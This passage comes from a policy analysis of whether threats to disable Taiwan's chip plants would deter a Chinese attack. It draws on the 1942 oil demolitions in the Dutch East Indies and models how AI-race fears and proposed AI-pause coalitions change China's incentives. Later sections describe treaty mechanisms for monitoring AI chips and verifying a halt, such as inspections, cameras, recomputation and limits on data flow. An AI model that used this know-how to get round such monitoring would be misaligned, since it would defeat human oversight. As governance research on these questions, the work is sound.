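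| 1942, year of the demolitions | Less than 3.6 million tons | Less than 50% |
| April 1942 to March 1943 | 4 million tons | About 55% |
| 1943, after repairs | 6.5 million tons | 90% |
| 1945 | 850,000 tons | About 12% |

Estimates of prewar output vary. De Vries gives about six million tons a year, which would mean output had fully recovered by 1943. Time's *Why Borneo Is Important* gives 61 million barrels, or roughly eight million tons, which would put 1943 output nearer 80% of the prewar level. On either estimate, Japan had restored most of the colony's output by the second year of its occupation.

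The shortfalls in 1942 and 1943 add up to more than four million tons, or about seven months of prewar production. Demolition caused only part of this, since the fighting also interrupted work. The loss was serious for Japan, but far smaller than the Dutch army had promised. Japanese crews got some installations at Palembang, Balikpapan and Tarakan running within weeks, according to van de Water. De Vries says production at the Palembang refineries resumed after six months. Both could be right if the crews started with the wells and the least damaged equipment.

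Results varied by location. Japan never restored Tarakan's oil output to its prewar level of about 400,000 barrels a month, roughly 8% of the colony's total.

Japan sent 4,000 oil technicians to the Indies for the repairs, about 70% of its oil industry's skilled workers. It briefly released Dutch and other Western engineers from internment, and made about 150 oil employees at Palembang work for it for almost a year before sending them to prison camps. It also opened technical schools for Indonesian workers, who moved into jobs that the Dutch had kept closed to them. De Vries thinks the local staff could hardly maintain the modern machinery, and blames this and a lack of investment for a later fall in production.

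Japan's worst problem was getting the oil home. Only 40% of the output between April 1942 and March 1943, about 1.6 million tons, went to Japan. De Vries puts Japan's wartime needs at 7.9 million tons a year or more, though its forces in the south could use some of the oil that wasn't shipped home. Allied attacks sank more and more tankers, and in January 1945 British aircraft bombed the Palembang refineries, which were then supplying three quarters of Japan's aviation fuel. These attacks, which the Allies could repeat, did far more lasting harm to Japan's supply than the demolitions of 1942.

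Other captured industries also declined under Japanese control. The Ombilin coal mines produced 228,724 tons in 1942 but only 50,324 tons in 1945, even though Japan looked for skilled workers and brought in machines from tin mines. Sugar output fell from 1.3 million tons to less than 100,000, partly because Japan needed sugar less than oil and converted some estates to other crops. But the coal mines show that an occupier can take over an industry whose output it wants and still fail to maintain production.

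### Oil wells and chip plants

Demolition would probably keep chip plants out of use for much longer than it kept Japan from the oil in the Dutch East Indies. Most of an oilfield's value is in the ground, where explosives can't reach it. If the Dutch wrecked or sealed a well, Japan could drill another nearby with equipment its own industry understood. A leading-edge chip plant has no such reserve, and China couldn't yet replace wrecked EUV machines without foreign suppliers.

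A refinery resembles a chip plant more than an oil well does, because it uses expensive equipment to turn a raw material into something more useful. American air planners thought refineries were the weak point in Japan's oil supply. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, one of their wartime planning documents, describes them as easy to damage and slow to repair, and notes that Japan had little spare refining capacity at home. But Japan had its own refineries and people who knew how they worked. China has chip engineers too, but it would depend on a single Dutch company for spare parts, a constraint Japan did not face in 1942.

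Chip plants are also easier to disable than an oil industry spread over several islands and hundreds of wells. Taiwan's EUV machines are in a few buildings, and if ASML's remote shut-off worked, an early landing by paratroopers, like the one at Pladjoe, could not prevent it. But the oil companies managed to limit the demolition at Pladjoe, and TSMC, its customers and Taiwan's government would have similar reasons to spare the chip plants, so the plants might not be disabled.

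The attacks that eventually cut Japan off from its oil would be much harder to copy against Taiwan's chips. Tankers had to cross thousands of kilometres of sea, where submarines could sink them. Taiwan is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast at its nearest point, and a cargo plane can carry a great many chips. Foreign governments would have a better chance of blocking the plants' supplies of parts and chemicals than their shipments of chips.

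Japan is also a less alarming precedent because oil is used up when it is burned, while chips last for years. An oil embargo gives a country a date by which its ships and aircraft will stop. A China that could buy no more advanced chips would have a growing disadvantage in computing, but its existing data centres would keep running, and its own plants would still make less advanced chips. Its leaders might come to find waiting intolerable, but they would not face a deadline like the one Suzuki gave Japan's leaders in September 1941.

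## Attacking Taiwan to cut off a rival's AI chips

Japan attacked the Dutch East Indies to get oil for itself, but China might attack Taiwan partly to stop the United States from getting chips, which it could do without capturing a working plant. The broken nest proposal relies on Beijing regretting the loss of the plants, but an attacker who wanted to deprive a rival of chips would welcome that loss.

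### A lead that depends on Taiwan

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) starts from the common view that American companies are only slightly ahead of Chinese ones in AI. Much of that lead comes from better processors, which TSMC makes in Taiwan and American export controls mostly keep out of China. The shortage has hurt Chinese companies. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China's computing power was limited, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, delayed a model because it lacked processors.

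Many American policymakers think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, may arrive within a few years. Some fear the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if China's leaders came to believe this and thought they were losing, they might look for ways to slow the United States. Attacking Taiwan could then help China both take control of the island and narrow the gap in AI.

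This incentive fades as production moves abroad, because the same attack would do less harm to American AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Until then, Beijing might see its opportunity slipping away. The period also includes several tense political dates. Xi has ordered China's military to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

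TSMC's plants in Arizona therefore give China a reason to wait until the United States needs Taiwan less, if fear of American intervention restrains it. But if China mainly wants to deprive the United States of chips, the plants give it a reason to attack sooner.

In 2026 that opportunity had barely begun to shrink. According to an analysis in Domino Theory early that year, most chips made in Arizona would keep going back to Taiwan for packaging for several years. An attack that stopped Taiwan's packaging plants would still delay nearly all of America's new AI processors, however many wafers Arizona made. To an attacker with this aim, new large packaging plants abroad matter more than new fabs.

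### Would an attack reverse America's advantage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would set Western AI back far more than Chinese AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They write that Western countries depend on Taiwan for chips, while China spends as much on its own chip industry every year as the United States set aside in its CHIPS Act of 2022. They think an invasion could turn the West's advantage in chips into a decisive Chinese advantage in AI, and perhaps make China the world's dominant power.

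The best figures for comparing the two countries come from Domino Theory and from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors produced in 2025, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's most advanced | About 4 million | About 160,000 | Domino Theory |
| AI processors available at the end of 2025 (projection) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | CSIS |
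| Yearly spending on AI infrastructure by the largest technology companies (early 2026 forecast) | $600 billion | $70 billion | Domino Theory |

The American production figure must cover chips that American companies designed and TSMC mostly made in Taiwan, while Huawei's chips are made in mainland China. If Taiwan's plants stopped, the United States would therefore lose far more new processors than China would, as Hendrycks and colleagues say.

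CSIS's projection probably overstates China's strength. It assumes that Huawei would make a total of 1.9 million processors across 2024 and 2025, but Domino Theory puts Huawei's 2025 output at about 200,000.

The claim that an invasion could reverse the advantage is harder to defend, because an attack would stop new processors from arriving but leave those in American data centres running. Let *A* be the computing power the United States already has and *a* what it adds each year. Let *K* and *k* be the same quantities for China. After *T* years, ignoring chips that wear out, the United States has

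(*A* + *aT*) / (*K* + *kT*)

times as much computing power as China. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States starts with 10 units and adds 5 a year, while China starts with 2 and adds 0.5. The American advantage then grows from 5 times to 6.7 times in two years of peace. If a war cut American additions by nine tenths, to 0.5 a year, the advantage would shrink to 3.7 times. If the war also halved China's additions, it would be 4.4 times.

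On these numbers, an attack would stop the gap from widening but leave the United States well ahead. To catch up within five years, China would have to add 2.1 units a year, more than four times its starting rate. RAND estimates that replacing Taiwan's output would take two to five years, so American supplies might recover before then. To pull ahead, China would need its own production to grow very rapidly during a long stoppage in Taiwan, when foreign suppliers would have strong reasons to cut China off.

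The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Domino Theory described Chinese models as several months behind in early 2026, about the same gap that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick had reported the previous summer. Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. Chinese companies may have kept up partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models.

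If Chinese developers can stay that close with so few chips, they have less to gain from cutting off American developers' chips. They also benefit when American models improve, because distillation gives them better answers to learn from. But however a developer trains its model, it needs many chips to run it for millions of users. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. An attack on Taiwan would leave the United States with its best models but limit how many more copies it could run.

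### Why destroying the plants would not deter this attacker

The earlier condition for China to invade left out deprivation gain. Let *Y* be what China would gain because its rivals lost Taiwan's chips. As before, *N* is China's gain from war compared with waiting, leaving the chips aside, *d* the chance that the plants end up destroyed, *M* the value of working plants and *X* the extra harm from their destruction. If rivals lose the chips whether China captures the plants or ruins them, China does better by invading if

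*N* + *Y* + (1 − *d*)*M* − *dX* > 0.

A threat to destroy the plants raises *d* but does not reduce *Y*. In the earlier example, with *N* at −3, *M* at 5 and *X* at 1, a chance of destruction above one third was enough to deter China. The chance has to exceed two thirds if *Y* is 2, and even certain destruction would not deter China if *Y* is 5.

The threat could also help an attacker whose invasion failed. If an automatic device destroyed the plants when the first troops came ashore, the United States might go without their chips for years even if Taiwan drove off the landing. Exports could have resumed after repairs if the plants had survived. In theory, China could therefore gain from a landing it expected to fail. Taiwan could reduce this danger by waiting to destroy the plants until it was close to defeat, or by relying on ASML's reversible shut-off.

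China could also destroy the plants itself. TSMC has its headquarters, its research centre and eight fabs in Hsinchu, all within range of Chinese missiles. The day after Trump met Xi in South Korea in 2025, China's embassy in Washington posted that a Chinese satellite system could observe Hsinchu's science park. The post was formally a warning to Taiwanese "separatist forces", but Domino Theory reads it as also hinting at what could happen if export controls continued. The timing makes that reading plausible, but a veiled threat made for bargaining is much weaker evidence that China would attack the plants than a plan to do so would be.

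Domino Theory concludes that China could not capture the plants in working order and that Beijing knows this. It argues that moving production abroad is dangerous because it could make disruption more tolerable, which might tempt Beijing to test whether the United States would respond. Moving production would make an attack less risky for China, but China would also gain less from cutting off other countries' chips, because they would lose less of their supply.

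The threat to destroy the plants still deters a government that wants to run them. Taiwan can't know whether Beijing would care more about running the plants or about cutting off the Americans' supply of chips. The same leaders could hope to use the plants themselves but be content to see the Americans lose them.

### Blockade and sabotage

China could cut off America's supply of chips with a blockade, without having to invade and occupy a hostile island. It could then lift the blockade in return for a concession, such as an end to export controls. Taiwan depends on imported gas, so its chip plants would probably stop within weeks even if China did not attack them.

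Domino Theory counts seven major Chinese exercises around Taiwan since August 2022. During one in 2025, Chinese forces rehearsed boarding ships and striking energy infrastructure, and during another they rehearsed keeping foreign forces out. The exercises show what China could do but little about its reasons, because they would look much the same if Beijing wanted only to force political concessions.

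Stopping AI chips would be more provocative than inspecting cargo ships. Advanced chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air, so China would have to close Taiwan's airspace as well, perhaps by threatening to shoot down foreign planes. Such a confrontation could vary widely. The 21 rounds of a blockade wargame published by The Republic of Agora (2025) covered scenarios from a blockade by China's non-military forces to a war in which the United States attacked targets on the Chinese mainland.

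Cyberattacks would be less risky. Domino Theory points out that even a limited attack could disrupt TSMC's production and slow the building of American AI data centres, without the political consequences of open force. China could also restrict rare earth exports, as it already has. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see its unprecedented use of those controls in 2025 as a sign that it is more willing to escalate, though they expect its economic leverage to decline.

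A government that wanted only to slow American AI would probably try these methods long before it invaded. An invasion would make sense mainly if Beijing also wanted the island. Depriving the United States of chips would then be an extra benefit.

### What China would lose

An attack on Taiwan would probably end much of China's own access to foreign technology. CSIS projects that about 2.7 million of China's 4.6 million AI processors are Nvidia models modified for the Chinese market. Nvidia had stopped licensed shipments by late 2026, but Chinese companies still rented processors abroad, and SMIC still depended on foreign machines that need parts and servicing. An embargo on those parts could reduce the output of Huawei's processors just when China hoped to catch up.

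The attack would also give other countries strong reasons to work together against China. Washington could ask South Korea and Japan, which would both suffer badly, to reserve Samsung's advanced production and scarce chemicals for AI processors. It could also move processors in the United States from the least important uses, such as advertising and entertainment, to military work and the most promising AI projects.

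American companies already have enough computing power to keep developing AI for some time. Domino Theory reported early in 2026 that xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft would each have at least a million AI processors that year. A leading American training run used about 100,000 at the time, according to CSIS's paper. The companies could therefore do much larger runs without another shipment from Taiwan, although they would need some processors to serve customers.

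An attack could decide a race to AGI only if it came at the right time. If the United States were a few months from AGI, it could probably finish with the processors it had. If AGI were ten years away, the country would have time to build plants elsewhere. The attack would matter most if AGI needed far more processors than the United States already had and would otherwise arrive before the lost production could be replaced.

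According to the forecast in CSIS's paper, a single leading model will need millions of processors by 2030, which would make a long interruption in chip supply more damaging. But China's leaders would be starting a war with a nuclear power without knowing when AGI will arrive or how many chips it will take.

### How Beijing sees advanced AI

China's leaders would have much less reason to risk such an attack if they did not think the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal of Chinese AI work, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise finds that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

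Chinese policy puts more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its "AI+" initiative of July 2025 directs AI towards manufacturing, robotics and other priority industries. According to Domino Theory, China makes more goods than the next four largest manufacturing countries combined, so it could earn a lot from models slightly worse than the best American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus to both limits on the industry and government policy, so some of it may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a settled view that AGI is unimportant.

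CNAS also argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than other methods. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If China's leaders agreed with Fearon, they would have less reason to fear losing an AI race, because they could expect to keep their nuclear deterrent.

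China's restrictions on American chips are further evidence that it does not expect an imminent and permanent defeat. In November 2025 it banned American AI chips from state-funded data centres and blocked ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from buying Nvidia processors. A government that thought its survival depended on the next two years of AI development would be unlikely to turn away computing power. Domino Theory suggests instead that Beijing refused weaker chips to press Washington for better ones, and Washington did approve sales of the more powerful H200. Even so, a desperate government would not think it had time for this kind of bargaining.

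CSIS's paper suggests what China would do instead of fighting. It describes four likely responses to export controls:

- making China's science and technology bureaucracy simpler and more centralised
- gathering scarce processors into a few very large clusters
- hiding both progress and weaknesses from the United States
- looking for other routes to powerful AI, such as new kinds of chips or programs that need less computing power.

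None of these involves attacking Taiwan. The paper is about competition under export controls, so there was no particular reason for it to cover war. But it shows that China has less drastic options than war, at least for now. It also predicts that the policy of gathering processors together will fail in the long run, when a single model needs millions of them. Waiting might then do China more harm than it did in 2026.

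Chinese leaders' views are hard to know and could change quickly. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that faster American progress and talk of an AI race could persuade Beijing to take AGI more seriously. Neither they nor Domino Theory quotes any Chinese official who recommends attacking Taiwan to deprive the United States of chips. An official who favored such an attack would have little reason to say so in public, but for now the case for this motive rests mainly on what China could gain.

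### Fear of falling behind as a cause of war

History offers some support for the idea that a country might attack a rival before it grows too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But no American government did either, and China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. Fear of a new weapon can make leaders consider war, but they may decide against it even when the weapon is much closer and better understood than AGI.

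Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would fight a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this becomes less likely as AI systems improve. An attack also might not end the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

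Games and models suggest more conflict. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players lead governments and AI companies. Players whose governments fall behind sometimes use military force to stop the front-runner from deploying "radically transformative AI". But the game assumes that such AI is possible, and players do not face the real consequences of the wars they start.

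RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* mathematically models the AI race between the United States and China. In its simplest version, the two countries would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. This result gets less stable when the model includes powerful new weapons or the chance to strike first. But sabotage can fall far short of war, and a model with two players can't show whether Taiwan would be the target.

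Uncertainty could make these fears worse. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when neither side can tell how close the other is. Beijing might attack to prevent a breakthrough that is still far off, or that would bring less power than it fears.

If fear of American AI is what would make China attack, threatening to wreck the plants leaves the cause untouched. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put avoiding a disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. Beijing would find American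 promises of restraint hard to check, especially while American companies were building ever larger data centres. But the two governments have begun to talk. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, and AI was again on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

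### A war that starts for other reasons

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that politics would still matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan. A war could begin because Taiwan moved towards independence, because Xi wanted to settle the matter while still in power, or because a collision at sea escalated. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would add to the tension and make such a crisis more likely to turn into war.

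AI could also affect how China fought a war it had started for political reasons. Chinese commanders would have reason to spare TSMC's plants if they hoped to use them afterwards, but to hit them early if they thought the plants would be useless to China and vital to American AI. The United States can reduce what it would lose in either case by building more fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan, though the most dangerous years may come before those plants are ready.

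## If a coalition pausing AI had already cut China off

The United States has withheld its best AI chips from China since 2022, mainly to stay ahead. A group of countries might one day withhold them to stop anyone from building AI that its members consider too dangerous. No such group exists, but researchers have published two detailed plans for one. Both plans rely on control of AI chips, most of which Taiwan makes. If China stayed outside such a group, it could face a firmer cut-off than it does now, and this would change its reasons for and against attacking Taiwan.

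### Two plans for a pause

The more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. Members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed. They would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000, into facilities open to inspectors. People could keep using existing AI models. The halt might last for decades.

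Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but the presumption would be against any sale to outsiders. Selling chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of everyone on the treaty's Executive Council. Any plant whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already proposed a milder version, in which only countries with certified AI rules could import the most advanced chips.

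If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, members could take "protective actions" against it, whether or not it had joined. They would normally start with sanctions and could go on to sabotage it with cyberattacks, seize chips and, as a last resort, launch military strikes. MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft as a way to avert military conflict, because countries could first try inspections and a dispute procedure. But the draft acknowledges that members might have to use force.

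Scher and colleagues expect China to be a founding member of the coalition, with China and the United States as the first two members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Scher and colleagues also write that Taiwan "complicates" their plan, because of its disputed status and because it makes most of the world's AI chips. They suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections of its chip plants as it already does for nuclear energy. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. As a founding member, China could then veto new EUV machines for Taiwan unless the chip arrangement included an exemption.

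The draft prohibits members from using protective actions as a pretext for taking territory, and rules out permanent occupation and annexation. As a member, China could not lawfully seize Taiwan's plants in the name of AI safety, but the rule would do little to restrain it if it had not joined.

The other plan is meant for middle powers, countries that cannot win an AI race and fear being at the mercy of whoever does. It could start without either superpower. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, which the European Union and India could roughly reach together. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, the penalties would grow from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation, and members would claim a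 right to use force in extreme cases. The plan's published summary mentions a devastating war between major powers as one danger of an AI race, but does not discuss Taiwan.

The 20% thresholds measure the coalition's size, but its power over AI would depend on a few suppliers. MIRI lists Taiwan and the Netherlands among the countries its own plan needs. Taiwan would find it very hard to join a group that withheld chips from the United States, its main source of weapons and the country most likely to fight for it. Washington could also press other members to leave one at a time. The plan's drafters accept this objection and suggest heavy penalties for leaving.

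Taiwan would probably be in the most danger if the United States, Taiwan and the main suppliers had joined the coalition but China had not. China's leaders might doubt that superintelligence was dangerous, refuse to let foreigners inspect military data centres, or suspect the United States of using a pause to preserve its lead. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) imagines a similar disagreement, in which one of the two countries is fairly sure that superintelligence would be fatal and the other is only doubtful enough to hesitate.

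The essay compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, including the one in which China's Communists and Nationalists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. That example is only partly reassuring, because the two sides resumed the civil war after Japan's defeat, and that war created the dispute over Taiwan.

### How this cut-off would differ from today's

Brookings notes that in 2025 the United States began requiring licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China and later reversed the decision, so Chinese companies can still hope that Washington will relax its chip controls. A coalition that believed AI chips created a risk of extinction would be much less likely to sell them to an outsider for money or a trade concession. By Copeland's reasoning about expected trade, China would then have less reason to value peace with its former suppliers.

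But China could end the cut-off by joining the coalition. It would gain access to AI chips and perhaps a veto on the Executive Council. In return, it would have to halt its most advanced AI work, restrict research and let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Leaving later would be difficult because a departing member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. Japan's leaders rejected a similar way out of the 1941 oil embargo.

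The draft by Scher and colleagues defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28 nm process or better, and members would need authorisation to sell even non-AI chips of this kind to outsiders. They could still sell older chips freely. China would still have a large supply to lose in a war if officials readily authorised sales of phone and car chips, but if they refused, it would already have lost much of that supply in peacetime.

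China would still have many AI processors. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. By their figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, so China could repeatedly break the treaty's training limit without getting any more chips from Taiwan.

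MIRI expects countries outside the agreement to gradually lose useful hardware as their chips break down and become obsolete. This would take longer in China because Huawei makes its own processors. But if China kept training large models, coalition members might try to sabotage or even bomb its data centres. China's leaders would then risk more than slower economic growth by waiting, and they might think the coalition would eventually attack them whatever they did about Taiwan.

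### A model of China's choice

Suppose that China's leaders compare attacking Taiwan with waiting. Let *p* be the chance that they would conquer the island, *V* the political value they put on holding it, and *S* what its chip plants would be worth to them in working order. Let *q* be the chance that the plants would be usable after a conquest.

Let *D* be the deprivation gain from its rivals' loss of chips, *R* the cost of restraint, *L* the supply loss, and *W* all other costs of war, including casualties, sanctions and the risk of nuclear escalation. Attacking looks better than waiting if

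*p*(*V* + *qS*) + *D* + *R* > *L* + *W*.

Foreign intervention enters the model in two places, since it would make conquest less likely and war more costly.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the reasons fit together. They are not estimates of what China's leaders think, and they can't be used to calculate the chance of a war. In every case, *p* is 0.6, *V* is 50 and *W* is 45. The last column gives the value of *W* at which attacking and waiting would be equally good.

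| Case | *S* | *q* | *D* | *R* | *L* | For attacking | Against attacking | Break-even *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade continues | 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 46 | 60 | 31 |
| Trade continues, and China believes the threat to destroy the plants | 20 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 43 | 65 | 23 |
| The coalition cuts China off | 40 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 3 | 72 | 48 | 69 |
| Cut-off, and China believes the threat | 40 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 3 | 65 | 48 | 62 |
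| Cut-off and threat, and China believes the coalition has halted its own AI work | 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 40 | 48 | 37 |

With trade, conquest is worth 0.6 × (50 + 10), or 36. Adding the deprivation gain and what China loses by holding back brings the case for attacking to 46, well below the 60 against it. If China also believes that Taiwan would destroy the plants, the case for waiting is stronger still.

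Cutting China off reverses the result, raising the case for attacking to 72 and lowering the case against to 48. Working plants are worth twice as much to China if it cannot buy their chips. China also has more to gain from depriving its rivals of those chips, and more to fear from waiting while its rivals keep using them.

If China believes the threat to destroy the plants, the 72 falls only to 65. China would no longer gain 12 from capturing the plants, but its gain from depriving rivals of chips rises by 5 because it expects them to go without for longer. The threat cannot add much to China's supply loss because the coalition has already stopped most of the supply.

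In the last case, the coalition has convinced China that its members have halted their AI development. Losing Taiwan's chips would still hurt the members, which use them to run existing models and for many other purposes, but it would no longer stop them from building stronger AI. China also has less reason to fear falling behind while it waits. With *D* and *R* both down to 5, waiting is again better for China, by 48 to 40.

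### Which changes matter most

Cutting China off raises the break-even cost of war from 31 to 69. Of that 38-unit rise, 12 units come from China having less chip supply left to lose in a war. The cut-off therefore removes most of the part of the silicon shield that rests on China's own need for chips, which is the effect McKinney warned of when he criticised export controls. The other 26 units come from larger gains from capture and deprivation and from a higher cost of restraint.

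China's situation in late 2026 is somewhere between the first and third cases, since it can buy Taiwan's ordinary chips but hardly any AI processors. A pause coalition that stopped only the sale of AI chips would therefore reduce China's supply loss by less than the table suggests, and would change China's expectations more than its current imports.

If *W* is 70 instead of 45, waiting is better in every case, but after the cut-off it is better by only 73 to 72 without the threat, compared with 85 to 46 when trade continues. A strong defence and the prospect of severe punishment can therefore keep the peace even during a cut-off, though with much less room for error.

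A coalition might punish an invasion more easily than separate governments could, because its members would already be coordinating their export controls and intelligence. But it could not deter an invasion by threatening sanctions it had already imposed. Under the middle-powers plan, China could face complete economic isolation before any war began if it kept developing advanced AI. It would then have little foreign trade left to lose by invading Taiwan, so *W* would be smaller.

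The model probably exaggerates the effect of the cut-off in one respect. It counts all of *R* as a benefit of attacking, even though a war might not resolve China's fears about waiting. Conquest could stop Taiwan from drifting towards independence, but it would not end a chip shortage if the plants were destroyed. *D* may also already include some of China's fear of falling behind in AI. If *R* falls to 5 in the case with a cut-off and a threat, attacking still scores higher than waiting, by 55 to 48. If *D* also falls from 20 to 10, waiting scores higher, by 48 to 45.

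The outcome thus depends on how China's leaders see advanced AI. Little evidence so far suggests they think the first country to build it would rule the others. But a coalition formed to prevent superintelligence would repeatedly tell them how powerful it might become. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who compare its powers to those people have traditionally ascribed to gods. Leaders who came to believe this but doubted the coalition's promise not to build superintelligence would give *D* and *R* very high values.

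After a cut-off, lowering the chance of conquest may also fail to deter China. In the case where China believes the threat, reducing *p* from 0.6 to 0.3 still leaves attacking slightly better, by 50 to 48, because China gets the full benefit of *D* and *R* even if its landing fails. If China avoids the cost of restraint only by conquering the island, the value of attacking falls to 39.5 and Taiwan's defence deters it. The ability to repel an invasion is therefore a less reliable deterrent against a government that mainly wants to take chips away from others.

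The threat to destroy the plants can be decisive when capturing them is China's main motive. If middle powers had withheld Taiwan's chips from both the United States and China, attacking Taiwan would deprive the Americans of little. But if China captured working plants, it would be the only superpower with a large supply of new AI chips. If *S* is 50, *q* 0.5, *D* 0, *R* 10 and *L* 3, the balance favours attacking by 55 to 48. If China believes the threat, the case for attacking falls to 40. The threat would also weaken the case for an American government to take control of the plants, though Washington would have easier ways than invasion to put pressure on Taiwan.

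China could also join the coalition, a choice the model leaves out. If China is cut off with no threat to Taiwan's plants, attacking is worth 24 more to it than waiting in the model, so joining would be better than attacking if it were worth over 24 more than waiting. The coalition could make joining worth more by offering AI chips, a veto on the Executive Council or help with inspection costs, without threatening Taiwan's plants.

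### Making the halt believable

The last case in the table requires China to trust its rivals' promise to halt. With a cut-off and a threat, the case for attacking is 65 if the coalition's halt is false and 40 if it is real. If China puts the chance that the halt is real at *h*, the expected case for attacking is 65 − 25*h*, which falls below the 48 against attacking only when *h* exceeds 68%.

A halt in AI work and a threat to destroy the plants could support each other. If China fully believed in the halt but expected to capture the plants in working order, attacking would still beat waiting by 52 to 48. The threat removes what China would still gain from capturing the plants, which makes waiting the better choice. McKinney and Harris's proposal would therefore be more useful to a coalition that had really stopped developing advanced AI than to one still racing to develop it.

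Some measures to verify a halt could begin at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared computation to see whether the results match, or limit the data passing between groups of chips so that they could answer users' questions but not train a large model together. Most of the methods in the paper still needed years of development in 2024.

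A government could also switch its chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats this as a last resort because people would also lose the use of existing AI. Inspecting those chips would not rule out secret data centres or research programmes. Governments may refuse to let inspectors into military sites even when they have nothing forbidden there, and rivals would find it hard to tell such a refusal from cheating.

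Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both be members of the coalition and have full access to its monitoring data. If China stayed out, the coalition would have to offer inspections to a country that accepted none in return. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement in a hypothetical story set in 2026. An American company builds an AI system that can do almost any remote job, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree to let China check that American work has slowed. Most of the monitoring applies to the United States, which has about 80% of the world's AI chips in the story. China may also get access to older models or a share of the economic gains.

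The story is not a forecast, but one of its ideas is useful for Taiwan. If the American government worried that fear of its AI might lead to war, it could let China inspect its data centres without waiting for China to accept the whole treaty. American companies and military leaders would object to giving a rival this access for nothing, but they might prefer it to a war over Taiwan.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure countries that feared its lead in powerful AI. It suggests, among other things, instructing AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty and designing hardware that keeps AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities. It also warns that rivals might risk nuclear escalation to prevent a threat to their sovereignty. If so, proof that the coalition had stopped developing AI could protect Taiwan more than another way to disable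 its plants would.

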